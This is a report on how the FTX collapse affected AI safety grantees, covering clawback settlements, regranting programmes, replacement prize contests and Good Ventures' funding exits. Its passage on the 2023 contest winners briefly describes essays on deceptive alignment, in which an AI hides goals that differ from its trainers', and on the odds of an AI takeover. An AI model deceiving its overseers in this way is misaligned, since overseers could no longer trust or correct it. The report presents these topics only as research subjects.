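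Recipients who acted in good faith have a defence, but only to the extent that they gave the company value, which the law defines as property or the settling of a debt. A shop that sold FTX $100,000 of computers can keep the money, but a charity that used a grant to study AI has probably given FTX nothing that counts as value. Readers of the counsel's post debated whether grantees had given FTX value under a related exception for preferences. One suggested that the grants had improved FTX's reputation. Another thought a bankruptcy court would care about FTX's financial value, which charitable work could not restore.

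A separate exemption can protect gifts to charity that are no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross annual income or are consistent with the donor's past giving. But it applies only when the donor is an individual, and the money behind the Future Fund came from companies.

The estate can also pursue people who received the money second-hand. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability of transferee of avoided transfer*, a later recipient is protected if it gave value in good faith and did not know that the original payment could be challenged. This mattered for the many researchers whose grants had passed through another charity. Every state also has its own rules on fraudulent transfers, which apply in bankruptcy too, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, and some cover payments made more than two years before the bankruptcy filing.

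Legal costs explain why most of these disputes end in a settlement or lapse. Suppose a charity received $1 million, and the estate has an 80 percent chance of winning a trial that would cost each side $150,000. The estate can expect to gain $650,000 from the trial ($800,000 less its costs), and the charity can expect to lose $950,000. Both do better if they settle for any amount in between. If the grant were $100,000 and the costs were the same, the estate would lose money by suing even if it were sure to win.

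The four grantees below had very different experiences.

| Grantee | FTX money | Outcome | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million received | Chose to return it, and did so by 2024, less costs | Continued |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million received | Estate went to court for records in October 2023; final outcome unclear | Continued |
| Effective Ventures (US and UK) | $26.8 million received in 2022 | Settled in 2023 for the full amount | Continued, with projects becoming independent |
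| Korbinian Kettnaker | $158,000 promised, none received | Left Cambridge in February 2023 | Stopped for at least the rest of that academic year |

### The Alignment Research Center's choice to repay

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. After the collapse, it decided to return the money without waiting for a court order. ARC's *Funding from FTX* says it did so because the money morally, "if not legally", belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly. By 2024 it had paid the money to FTX's estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

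ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARC of $1.25 million over two years. The record describes the grant as general support, and it may be a coincidence that the amount matched the FTX grant, but ARC clearly did not have to sacrifice its research to do what it thought was right. ARC acknowledged that the question was harder for groups that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

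Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against this kind of repayment in *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money*. He treated a grant as pay for work, so people who had done the work or were still going to do it had every right to keep the money. He thought those who could no longer do the work might return part of the money once it was clear that FTX's customers would receive it, but could keep enough to cover a month of job searching. By this standard, ARC could have kept its grant and done the research.

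In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a grantee with $6,000 of FTX money left over came to the opposite conclusion. The grantee argued that nobody could earn stolen money after the fact, and that it was best to return it to the victims through the estate or give it to charity. The discussion there also distinguished charities, which have less to spend on their mission if they repay a grant, from individuals, who would have worked for nothing. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for a student who spent six months on a project than for an organisation with money in the bank.

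FTX had publicly committed at least 1 percent of its fee revenue to its foundation, but the foundation's grants came from a variety of bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's own. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) repeats this finding from Ray's earlier investigation. The bankruptcy court appointed Cleary as an independent examiner to review the inquiries into FTX.

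ARC had said it might change its mind if customers and creditors were "unexpectedly made whole". The estate began repaying customers in February 2025 under a plan that CoinDesk (2024) valued at up to $16.3 billion for customers and creditors. *Defunct crypto exchange FTX begins to repay customers* (McGrath, 2025) reported that customers got back only a fraction of their crypto holdings. A customer who had held bitcoin through the collapse could reasonably say they had not been made whole.

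### The Center for AI Safety's dispute with the estate

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had received much more than ARC and did not volunteer to return it. On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain information about payments to the center and any contracts behind them. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports a total of at least $6.5 million. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that FTX sent the money between May and September 2022 and that the center had rejected the estate's earlier requests.

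This was a demand for information, a step short of a lawsuit for the money. Before the estate could recover a donation, it had to show that FTX had paid for it, which Cleary reports was partly why its negotiations with charities were long. With less cooperative recipients, Sullivan & Cromwell used Rule 2004, a bankruptcy procedure that lets an estate seek documents and testimony before it sues. Cleary mentions, without naming it, one organisation that the firm took to court to force an answer. The description fits the Center for AI Safety.

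It is unclear how the dispute ended. The center may have settled privately, or the estate may have dropped the matter after seeing the records. The center survived. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists revenue of $10.2 million and an operating budget of $7.2 million for the 2024 filing year, with no single funder providing half or more of the revenue. Repaying the full $6.5 million would have equaled about nine-tenths of that budget. Open Philanthropy, the center's largest known institutional supporter, made its exit grant in the same month as the estate's motion, so the center had to plan for a possible repayment just as it was losing that support.

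### Effective Ventures' two settlements

Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one American and one British, that provided a legal home for other projects. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. On 14 November 2023, the FTX estate asked the court to approve a settlement in which the American charity would pay more than $22.5 million, as Cameron reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (2023). Zachary Robinson, who led the American charity, later put the total at $26,786,503 in *EV updates*.

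The totals differ because the larger one also includes the British charity. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, noticed that the UK's Charity Commission had reported a repayment of only $4,246,503 and asked whether the figures conflicted. Another reader confirmed that the commission had examined only the British charity. The numbers add up exactly:

$22,540,000 (US) + $4,246,503 (UK) = $26,786,503.

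This was everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue. The estate therefore recovered about 89 percent of what that charity had received from FTX.

Effective Ventures could be asked to return the money without having done anything wrong. The charities paid in full, even though an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned from the law firm Mintz found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the criminal fraud. Mintz carried out dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of documents.

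A reader of Habryka's post who had gone through the court papers thought the most likely explanation was that the American charity had no workable defence for keeping the 2022 money. By paying all of it, the charity avoided a dispute over the older gifts, where the estate's case was weaker. It may also have worried about how a court fight with the victims of a fraud would look. The settlement released it from further demands for information, but the reader doubted that this was the main reason for settling, because the estate could still demand information from the British charity.

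Robinson wrote that all the settlement money had either come from FTX originally or been set aside with the support of the donor who gave it. He did not name that donor, but Habryka guessed it was Open Philanthropy. The American charity's FTX money had been mostly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, with $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship and about $750,000 each for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. According to a reply on Habryka's post, none of the projects had to find extra money, and new donations would not go towards the settlement. However, whatever the unnamed donor contributed could no longer fund anything else.

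The research and other work continued, but Robinson said in the same announcement that all the projects would become independent legal entities over the next one to two years. He expected some friction but thought that events since FTX's collapse had made the disadvantages of centralisation much clearer.

GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Ventures Fund, and in May 2022 directed it to the charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs, so the estate would recover the full grant minus those costs. GiveWell agreed and returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024. The deal ensured that the charities that had received the money would not face claims of their own.

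### Students and academics

Individual grantees had no other donors or legal department to fall back on. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, after winning a $158,000 grant from the Future Fund. He told Reuters that he had expected the money in time for his first end-of-term bill. It had not arrived when FTX failed, and at first he did not realise that the collapse affected him.

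His tuition cost about £27,000 a year and his stipend was £18,000. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another source of funding. When he could not, he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, describes him as having dropped out, though the arrangement in principle allowed him to return.

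Howcroft used announcements on the Future Fund's website to count at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. University projects were awarded more than $13 million in total, about a tenth of the fund's June 2022 total. Some researchers had already received at least part of their award and, unlike Kettnaker, worried about having to return money. One American beneficiary was trying to return more than $150,000, and believed, based on online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000.

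In February 2023 the estate publicly asked recipients of FTX payments to return them by the end of the month, without mentioning the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people with Future Fund grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None had received a formal demand by April, and many planned to wait. The threat of clawback could interrupt research even if the estate never made a claim, because a postdoctoral researcher in this position could not safely spend a grant they had already received.

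Some of the help for individuals came from Open Philanthropy, which gave a total of $753,162 to support career transitions for people who had lost Future Fund money. The total was less than five times Kettnaker's grant, and it was meant to help people change plans, not necessarily finish their original research. Open Philanthropy recorded its support for organisations separately.

Kettnaker's grant was the smallest of the four, but his is the clearest case here of the collapse stopping someone's research, probably because he depended entirely on the grant and had only weeks to replace it. Journalists look for people with striking losses, so his case does not show how common this outcome was among the fund's student grantees.

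### What the estate recovered from charities

Sullivan & Cromwell gave Cleary a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. Sullivan & Cromwell and a second firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, contacted more than 300 nonprofits that had together received over $200 million, starting with the largest donations. By March 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million, roughly a third of the total, from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. Effective Ventures alone would account for almost two-fifths of the $70 million.

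In October 2024 the estate announced further settlements with Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Evolve Bank, worth about $21 million together, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024). The bank's share was $12.77 million, leaving about $8 million from the charity. Stanford University had promised to return more than $5.5 million, mostly gifts for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. The estate also sued Lightcone, which settled.

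Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that recovering the smallest donations would cost more than they were worth. Open Philanthropy's legal team was cautious about this conclusion in *FTX Examiner Report*, because it knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters. The Future Fund's figures support the firm's conclusion. In June 2022 its 119 awards below $50,000 averaged about $17,000, and legal fees in a contested case could easily reach that amount.

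Some people questioned whether repayment made sense once the estate expected to pay general unsecured creditors more than the full amount of their claims. An anonymous writer who had dealt with the estate argued in *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible* that a charity forced to repay a grant could usually join those creditors and claim the money back. Repaying money only to get it back would be pointless, and at least one charity's lawyer was looking into whether the charity could skip both steps.

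The writer was not a lawyer and took much of the legal explanation from a conversation with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had listed an important exception, that a court might refuse creditor status to a charity that had given nothing in exchange for its grant. A reader pointed to this exception and argued that an insolvent company should be paying its creditors, so a charity's fair share of its assets might well be zero. The writer replied that FTX's former managers had valued the grantees' work. That reply seems weak given how the law defines value, but it might have helped a charity negotiate, unless the charity had already signed a settlement giving up any such claim.

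The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file new clawback suits. It filed more than thirty cases of various kinds within a few days in November 2024, according to Molly White, who writes a cryptocurrency newsletter. Several were against political committees and nonprofits. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy's counsel wrote in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that grantees should now be safe from new suits unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend the deadline.

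One reader, whose grant had probably been too small to be worth pursuing, then gave all of it to GiveWell's recommended charities and GiveDirectly. A grantee in New Zealand was less certain, because the estate might be able to sue under local law, which allowed six years to bring a claim. He doubted the estate would hire New Zealand lawyers over a small grant, but advised people outside the United States with large grants to keep the risk in mind.

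Suits filed before the deadline could continue for years. A case against the Goodly Institute (Goodly Labs) had been before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware since 2024 when the court issued its *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) on 27 February 2026. The plaintiff was the FTX Recovery Trust, which now pursues the estate's remaining claims.

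## Small grants, regranting and research prizes after the Future Fund

Regrantors made 110 of the 119 awards below $50,000 in the Future Fund's June 2022 breakdown. When the fund closed, a student hoping to spend a summer on AI safety lost both the money and the regrantors who could approve a grant. The fund's research prizes ended too, including one of up to $1.5 million for changing the fund's mind about AI.

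### How the regrantors worked

The FTX Future Fund team tried regranting with 20 people in late February 2022 and expanded it to more than 100 in early April. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. More than 50 other people became grant recommenders, who had no budgets but could submit proposals on a short form, and the team gave their recommendations some deference. The team assigned people to the two programmes partly at random, so comparing the results could have shown whether control of a budget led to better grants. It planned a systematic review for October, a month before it resigned.

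The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. Still, more than half of regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

Staff thought that about 80 percent of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. They also thought they would not have heard of most of the projects otherwise. If they were right, the regrantors were useful mainly for finding people and only occasionally for disagreeing with staff about whom to fund. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

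Regrantors had made 60 AI grants totaling $11 million. The $5 million for Ought was nearly half of that, and the other 59 grants averaged roughly $100,000. Up to $490,000 went to the ML Safety Scholars Program, which taught machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks. AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey of AI experts. Regrantors also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students' summer projects, most of them in AI safety.

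Across all causes, the 110 regrants below $50,000 totaled $2 million, while 11 large ones totaled $23 million. Another funder could therefore have replaced most of the regrants for a small part of the money, if it had people who could find the recipients.

### Who took over from the regrantors

Through its call for grantees affected by the Future Fund's collapse, Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise beyond their training data. The grant was almost half as large as the total career-transition funding Open Philanthropy gave to people who had lost Future Fund support. The call helped people who already had a proposal, but it could do less for those a regrantor would have had to find.

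Someone who needed $20,000 could also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). But the Future Fund had made its $2 million of small awards in under four months, a pace of more than $6 million a year. The LTFF gave about $5–6 million a year through 2024, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so it would have had to roughly double its budget to take on the Future Fund's small grants too. The LTFF ran short of money in 2023, and Open Philanthropy offered to match donations to it. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap in AI safety, because the Future Fund's small awards covered all its causes.

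Lightspeed Grants, which opened in 2023, used the S-process, the algorithm behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes a version in which evaluators rank projects and each donor decides how much to rely on each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $300,000 project, a donor giving away $2 million would pay $200,000 and one giving away $1 million would pay $100,000. Donors still rely on other people's knowledge, as the Future Fund did, but an evaluator cannot spend a budget alone.

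Manifund stayed closer to the Future Fund's model. Austin Chen founded it in 2023 after working at Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company that had received a $1 million investment through the Future Fund's regrantors. Manifund's regrantors choose which projects to fund, and its proposals and grants are public. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor who had added up the Future Fund's awards in December 2022, now leads a $500,000 fund that aims to make grant decisions within a week. In the first ten months of 2026, Manifund sent $7.05 million to about 167 projects, including donations that did not go through regrantors.

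The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a larger programme of this kind, Speculation Grants. Around 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and the combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. A Speculation Grant guarantees the project a place in the next full round, so other evaluators soon check the original grantmaker's choice.

Regranting was therefore available again in 2023, but with much less money. Even in 2026, the speculators' budgets and all of Manifund's giving came to about $27 million, roughly a quarter of what the Future Fund had set aside for six months. That total is closer to the $31 million that the Future Fund's regrantors had actually used by mid-June 2022.

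### A prize for changing the Future Fund's mind

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Beckstead thought it "really possible" that the fund's work on AI was a mistake, that it should do even more, or that it was working on the wrong part of the problem. The answer could affect how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

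Beckstead published his own probabilities and how far an entrant would have to move them to win. The last column gives the range of views on the panel that judged Open Philanthropy's later contest.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | Prize of $500,000 | Prize of $1.5 million | Open Philanthropy's panel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | Move to 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% | About 10% to 45% |
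| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | Move to 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% | About 5% to 50% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | Move to 30% | None | Not asked |

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a drastic, lasting loss of humanity's potential.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how hard these prizes were to win. It multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 15 percent is odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.18, and 35 percent is odds of 0.54. Moving Beckstead from 15 to 35 percent therefore required evidence about three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Moving him above 75 percent required a factor of 17. A factor of three is plausible for a good new argument, but Beckstead and his colleagues had already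 read much of the literature, and only work published after the announcement could win.

Entrants could also win without changing the numbers that much. The fund offered $200,000 each for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions and for the standard critique of the fund's position. It also promised at least $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to at least three more. These prizes would total at least $195,000 unless someone won a larger prize, in which case the fund might give fewer of them.

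The fund's staff would judge whether someone had changed their minds, so a good entry could lose if they were stubborn. As a check, the forecasting company Good Judgment was to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The panel would independently review some entries and could trigger further prizes if it thought the staff had overlooked a winner.

The contest was supposed to close on 23 December. After FTX failed, Beckstead wrote in a personal capacity that the fund was very unlikely to pay. One entrant, who had spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend five more, asked in *Will AI Worldview Prize funding be replaced?* whether another funder would fund the prize instead.

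### Open Philanthropy's replacement contest

On 21 November 2022, ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy promised a new contest so that work already under way for the Future Fund's prize would not go to waste (Schukraft 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It would have a smaller prize pool and different judges. Beckstead added a note to his original post, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, encouraging entrants to save their work for the new contest. The contest opened in March 2023, closed on 31 May, and accepted anything first published since 23 September 2022, the date of the Future Fund's announcement.

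Open Philanthropy (2023) offered two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000, or $225,000 in total. The top prize was one-thirtieth of the Future Fund's, but the total was slightly more than the $195,000 that the Future Fund had promised to give if nobody moved its estimates far enough. The new contest therefore offered much less to someone who expected to overturn Beckstead's views, but about as much to someone who hoped to write one of the six best essays.

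Open Philanthropy asked about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, but dropped the Future Fund's prize thresholds. Judges gave two-thirds of the weight to considerations that changed their beliefs and one-third to clearer concepts. An essay could count as changing a judge's beliefs without changing the judge's central estimate. Thresholds would have been awkward because the judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 already ranged from one of the Future Fund's $500,000 thresholds to the other, so entrants had no single number to move.

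The contest also no longer had an outside check. The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees, including some from its global health team, and there was no separate jury of superforecasters. A reader of the pre-announcement had asked for judges from outside effective altruism, fearing that the movement was becoming an echo chamber.

Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions. According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the two first prizes went to:

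- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who used the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know, to argue that markets were not expecting AGI within 30 years, whether aligned or not
- Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its alignment does not survive

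David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its trainers' goals but pursues others, is less than 1 percent likely by default. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for estimating the chance of an AI takeover from the record of comparable events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won third prizes, Cohen for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe and Bates for studying how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records the full $225,000 as awarded that August.

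Some readers took the list of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI, and one was upset that it would send this signal at such an urgent time. The organiser replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The contest had sought the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's outlook, so the winners were likely to be more sceptical than the judges. The organiser gave no examples of essays that had changed a judge's mind, and one reader who found the reply reasonable asked whether there were any.

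Open Philanthropy's spending doesn't suggest that it changed its views either, since its technical AI safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. The Future Fund never judged its entries. So there is no public case of either funder changing an estimate because of an essay it asked for.

Open Philanthropy said that the best recent challenge to its views on AI came from outside the contest, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, starting before either prize existed. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but it gave the institute a separate award of $75,000 for the results. In December 2022 it also recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research, 28 times the contest's prize money. Prizes for criticism thus continued after the Future Fund collapsed, but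 Open Philanthropy put far more money into an institution that studies forecasts than into prizes for individual critics.

It is unclear how much new work the prizes prompted. The researcher porby, who already had a part-time AI safety grant, said that the week spent on a Future Fund entry would otherwise have gone to non-AI business, and that the essay would almost certainly not exist without a financial incentive. Porby had also noticed that prizes give people a reason to withhold ideas so that their entries look more original. Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that contests led to much more good work than entrants would have done without them. Porby's account is good evidence about one essay, but people whom the prize did not prompt to write anything new had little reason to comment.

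Some of the criticism written that autumn attracted readers but won no prize. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" first among the essays tagged for the original contest, but she was not among Open Philanthropy's winners.

### Other contests that lost their sponsor

Another funder replaced the Future Fund as backer of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. In one winning task, the model is told to end a quotation with "heavy" and then given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to ignore the instruction and write "fonder". The Future Fund was to provide the prize money, up to $250,000 if the organisers awarded every prize. The contest, run through the research nonprofit FAR AI, closed on 27 October 2022,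 two weeks before FTX went bankrupt.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the prize drew 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, totaling $55,000. They thank Open Philanthropy for funding the prize, and Open Philanthropy records a grant of $49,500 for it, equal to 90% of the prize money.

Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five $20,000 second prizes. The organisers say that no task met their criteria, mainly because none demonstrated a serious enough failure in the real world. The timing suggests that the collapse didn't force this decision, because they also awarded only third prizes in the first round, and they decided those before the October deadline, when they still expected the Future Fund to pay. The contest also helped show that a trend among small models can mislead people about large ones, since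 researchers later found that performance on 7 of the 11 winning tasks began to recover in still larger models.

The Center for AI Safety cancelled a contest for benchmarks, or standard tests, that would measure progress in AI safety. *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered at least $100,000 and up to $500,000 in total, with support from the Future Fund's regranting programme, and was to accept entries until August 2023. Oliver Z, who worked with the center, confirmed that a competition had lost its funding because of FTX, and he appears to have meant this one.

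In March 2024, 16 months after the collapse, the center opened a similar contest called SafeBench with $250,000 from a new sponsor, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy (Center for AI Safety, *$250K in Prizes*, 2024). It drew nearly a hundred submissions and awarded the full sum to eight of them (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #53*). The prize money was half the earlier maximum and came too late to help anyone who had been preparing an entry in November 2022.

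Contestants also worried about clawback. In *Source of funding*, hrosspet (2022) asked on 31 December whether FTX money funded the Autocast forecasting competition, because that would affect how risky it was to win. According to a reply in early January, Open Philanthropy had not yet decided whether to fund the competition.

Open Philanthropy therefore rescued one contest that had already closed and replaced another at a smaller scale, for a total of only $274,500. The cancelled benchmark contest might have cost up to $500,000 and still had nine months to run.

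### Small grants up to 2026

In August 2026, almost four years after the Future Fund collapsed, the LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping down and closing the LTFF. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, but it made only 20 of them, totaling $1.2 million, in 2025.

The LTFF had been short of money for its applicants in 2023, but it closed with about $3.7 million left, three times what it had given in 2025. By 2026 it lacked people who wanted to keep choosing grantees. The departing lead wrote that other funders now ran large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy, and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics also created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund.

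EA Funds, the centre's grantmaking arm, opened the Transformative AI Fund on the same day, under Lowe Lundin. The new fund also belongs to the centre and has much the same scope, but different people run it. The departing lead did not want to pass on the LTFF's name, because its record reflected the judgement of particular people and a new team should earn its own. About $0.9 million of the remaining money went to the new fund as a seed grant. The other $2.8 million was for existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together.

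The two teams disagree about how to choose small grants well. The LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, and its departing lead thinks full-time grantmakers struggle to develop deep views of their own. Lundin's fund is hiring full-time staff because it wants to answer applicants quickly and reliably. It argues that new organisations are scarce and that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. The LTFF's slowness in its final years is evidence for using full-time staff, at least for the routine work of answering applicants. However, the new fund had not published any grants by 1 November 2026, so there were none by which to judge it.

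BlueDot Impact, which began by running AI safety courses, now makes far more small grants than either. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants, almost all of them that year, totalling $9.15 million. In September it took over Coefficient Giving's programme for people moving into the field. The table compares the speed and scale of these programmes with the Future Fund's regranting.

| Programme | Size of grant or budget | Time to decide | Scale |
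|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regranting, 2022 | Mostly below $50,000 | Usually within 72 hours | $31 million by mid-June |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | Part of BlueDot's $9.15 million |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Usually $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days on average | Part of BlueDot's $9.15 million |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | As little as a few days | $7.05 million in ten months of 2026 |
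| Speculation Grants | Budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 per person | Faster than the main round | About $20 million in budgets |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually below $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, with delays | About $0.9 million to start |

Open calls returned as well. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, finished awarding $1 million to 33 of 581 applications. It accepted about 6 percent, close to the Future Fund's 4 percent, but had one twenty-sixth as much money.

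For a student who needs a few thousand dollars this month, the current system is probably as good as the Future Fund's, though it took more than three years to reach this scale. The system is less independent than one might expect from the number of programmes. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot $25.6 million, more than a third of the $71 million that BlueDot says it has raised.

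## Good Ventures' 2024 exits and the dispute over them

When the Future Fund closed, many of its grantees turned to Open Philanthropy, and so in practice to Good Ventures. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some kinds of work. Unlike FTX, it had not run out of money, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving through Open Philanthropy.

Good Ventures said it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, but by default it would take on no new causes in the near term. It stressed that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and that the exits did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

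Good Ventures attributed the exits to its leaders' limited attention. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and had quickly added many focus areas as they increased their giving to meet that goal. Each area took up leaders' time and energy, which earlier plans had not properly allowed for. Good Ventures now wanted fewer strategies, which its leaders believed in more and had time to engage with. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would take some of them.

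Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise. He said Good Ventures would not fund, for example, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. He also called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks.

Habryka, who runs Lightcone, later estimated that Good Ventures granted about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, which would make 5 percent about $30 million. But Good Ventures' percentages are shares of its own budget, so they are a poor guide to the effect on the fields it left. Suppose it gives $100 million a year to a focus area, including $8 million to a sub-cause that gets only $1 million from other funders. Leaving the sub-cause would cut Good Ventures' spending on the focus area by 8 percent and the sub-cause's total funding by almost 90 percent.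 The percentages also leave out any subject Good Ventures had declined to enter, because it was not yet funding that subject.

### Reconstructing the list

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes. Moskovitz wrote on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, that extra information would give people more to attack. He later clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who would want to debate where he had drawn the borders. He has since deleted his account, so the forum now shows his comments as anonymous, but a copy of his profile shows several under his name.

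The secrecy undercut the hope that other donors would step in, since they could not fill gaps they did not know about. Five months after the announcement, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (Tremlett, 2024) asked organisations what they had lost. Kieran Greig of Rethink Priorities replied that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and that this funding had supported much of the group's recent research.

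Later that month Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy grants, confirmed in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. In the same discussion, a reader named Jason argued that a funder this important to a field should be open about what it will not support, because someone who learned that Good Ventures had ruled out a subject they cared about might decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working on it.

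The table combines these statements with others by Berger, Moskovitz and Habryka. Macrostrategy is research on which large choices matter most for humanity's long-run future.

| Subject | Exit or refusal to enter | Evidence | Position after 1 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Refusal to enter | Berger confirmed it in June 2024 | Open to recommendations |
| Invertebrate welfare | Exit | Grantees reported it, and Moskovitz used insects as an example of low conviction | No change announced |
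| Wild-animal welfare | Exit | Grantees reported it | No change announced |
| Rationality community building | Exit | Habryka reported it, and Moskovitz confirmed that he was withdrawing from the community | No change announced |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy | Probably a refusal to enter | Muehlhauser confirmed it in November 2024 | Open to a wider range, case by case |
| Some macrostrategy and futurism | Unclear | Berger confirmed it indirectly by announcing the change in 2025 | Open to a wider range, case by case |
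| Research on raising human intelligence | Unclear | Habryka reported it | No change announced |
| Community building for high-school students | Exit | One grantee reported it | No change announced |

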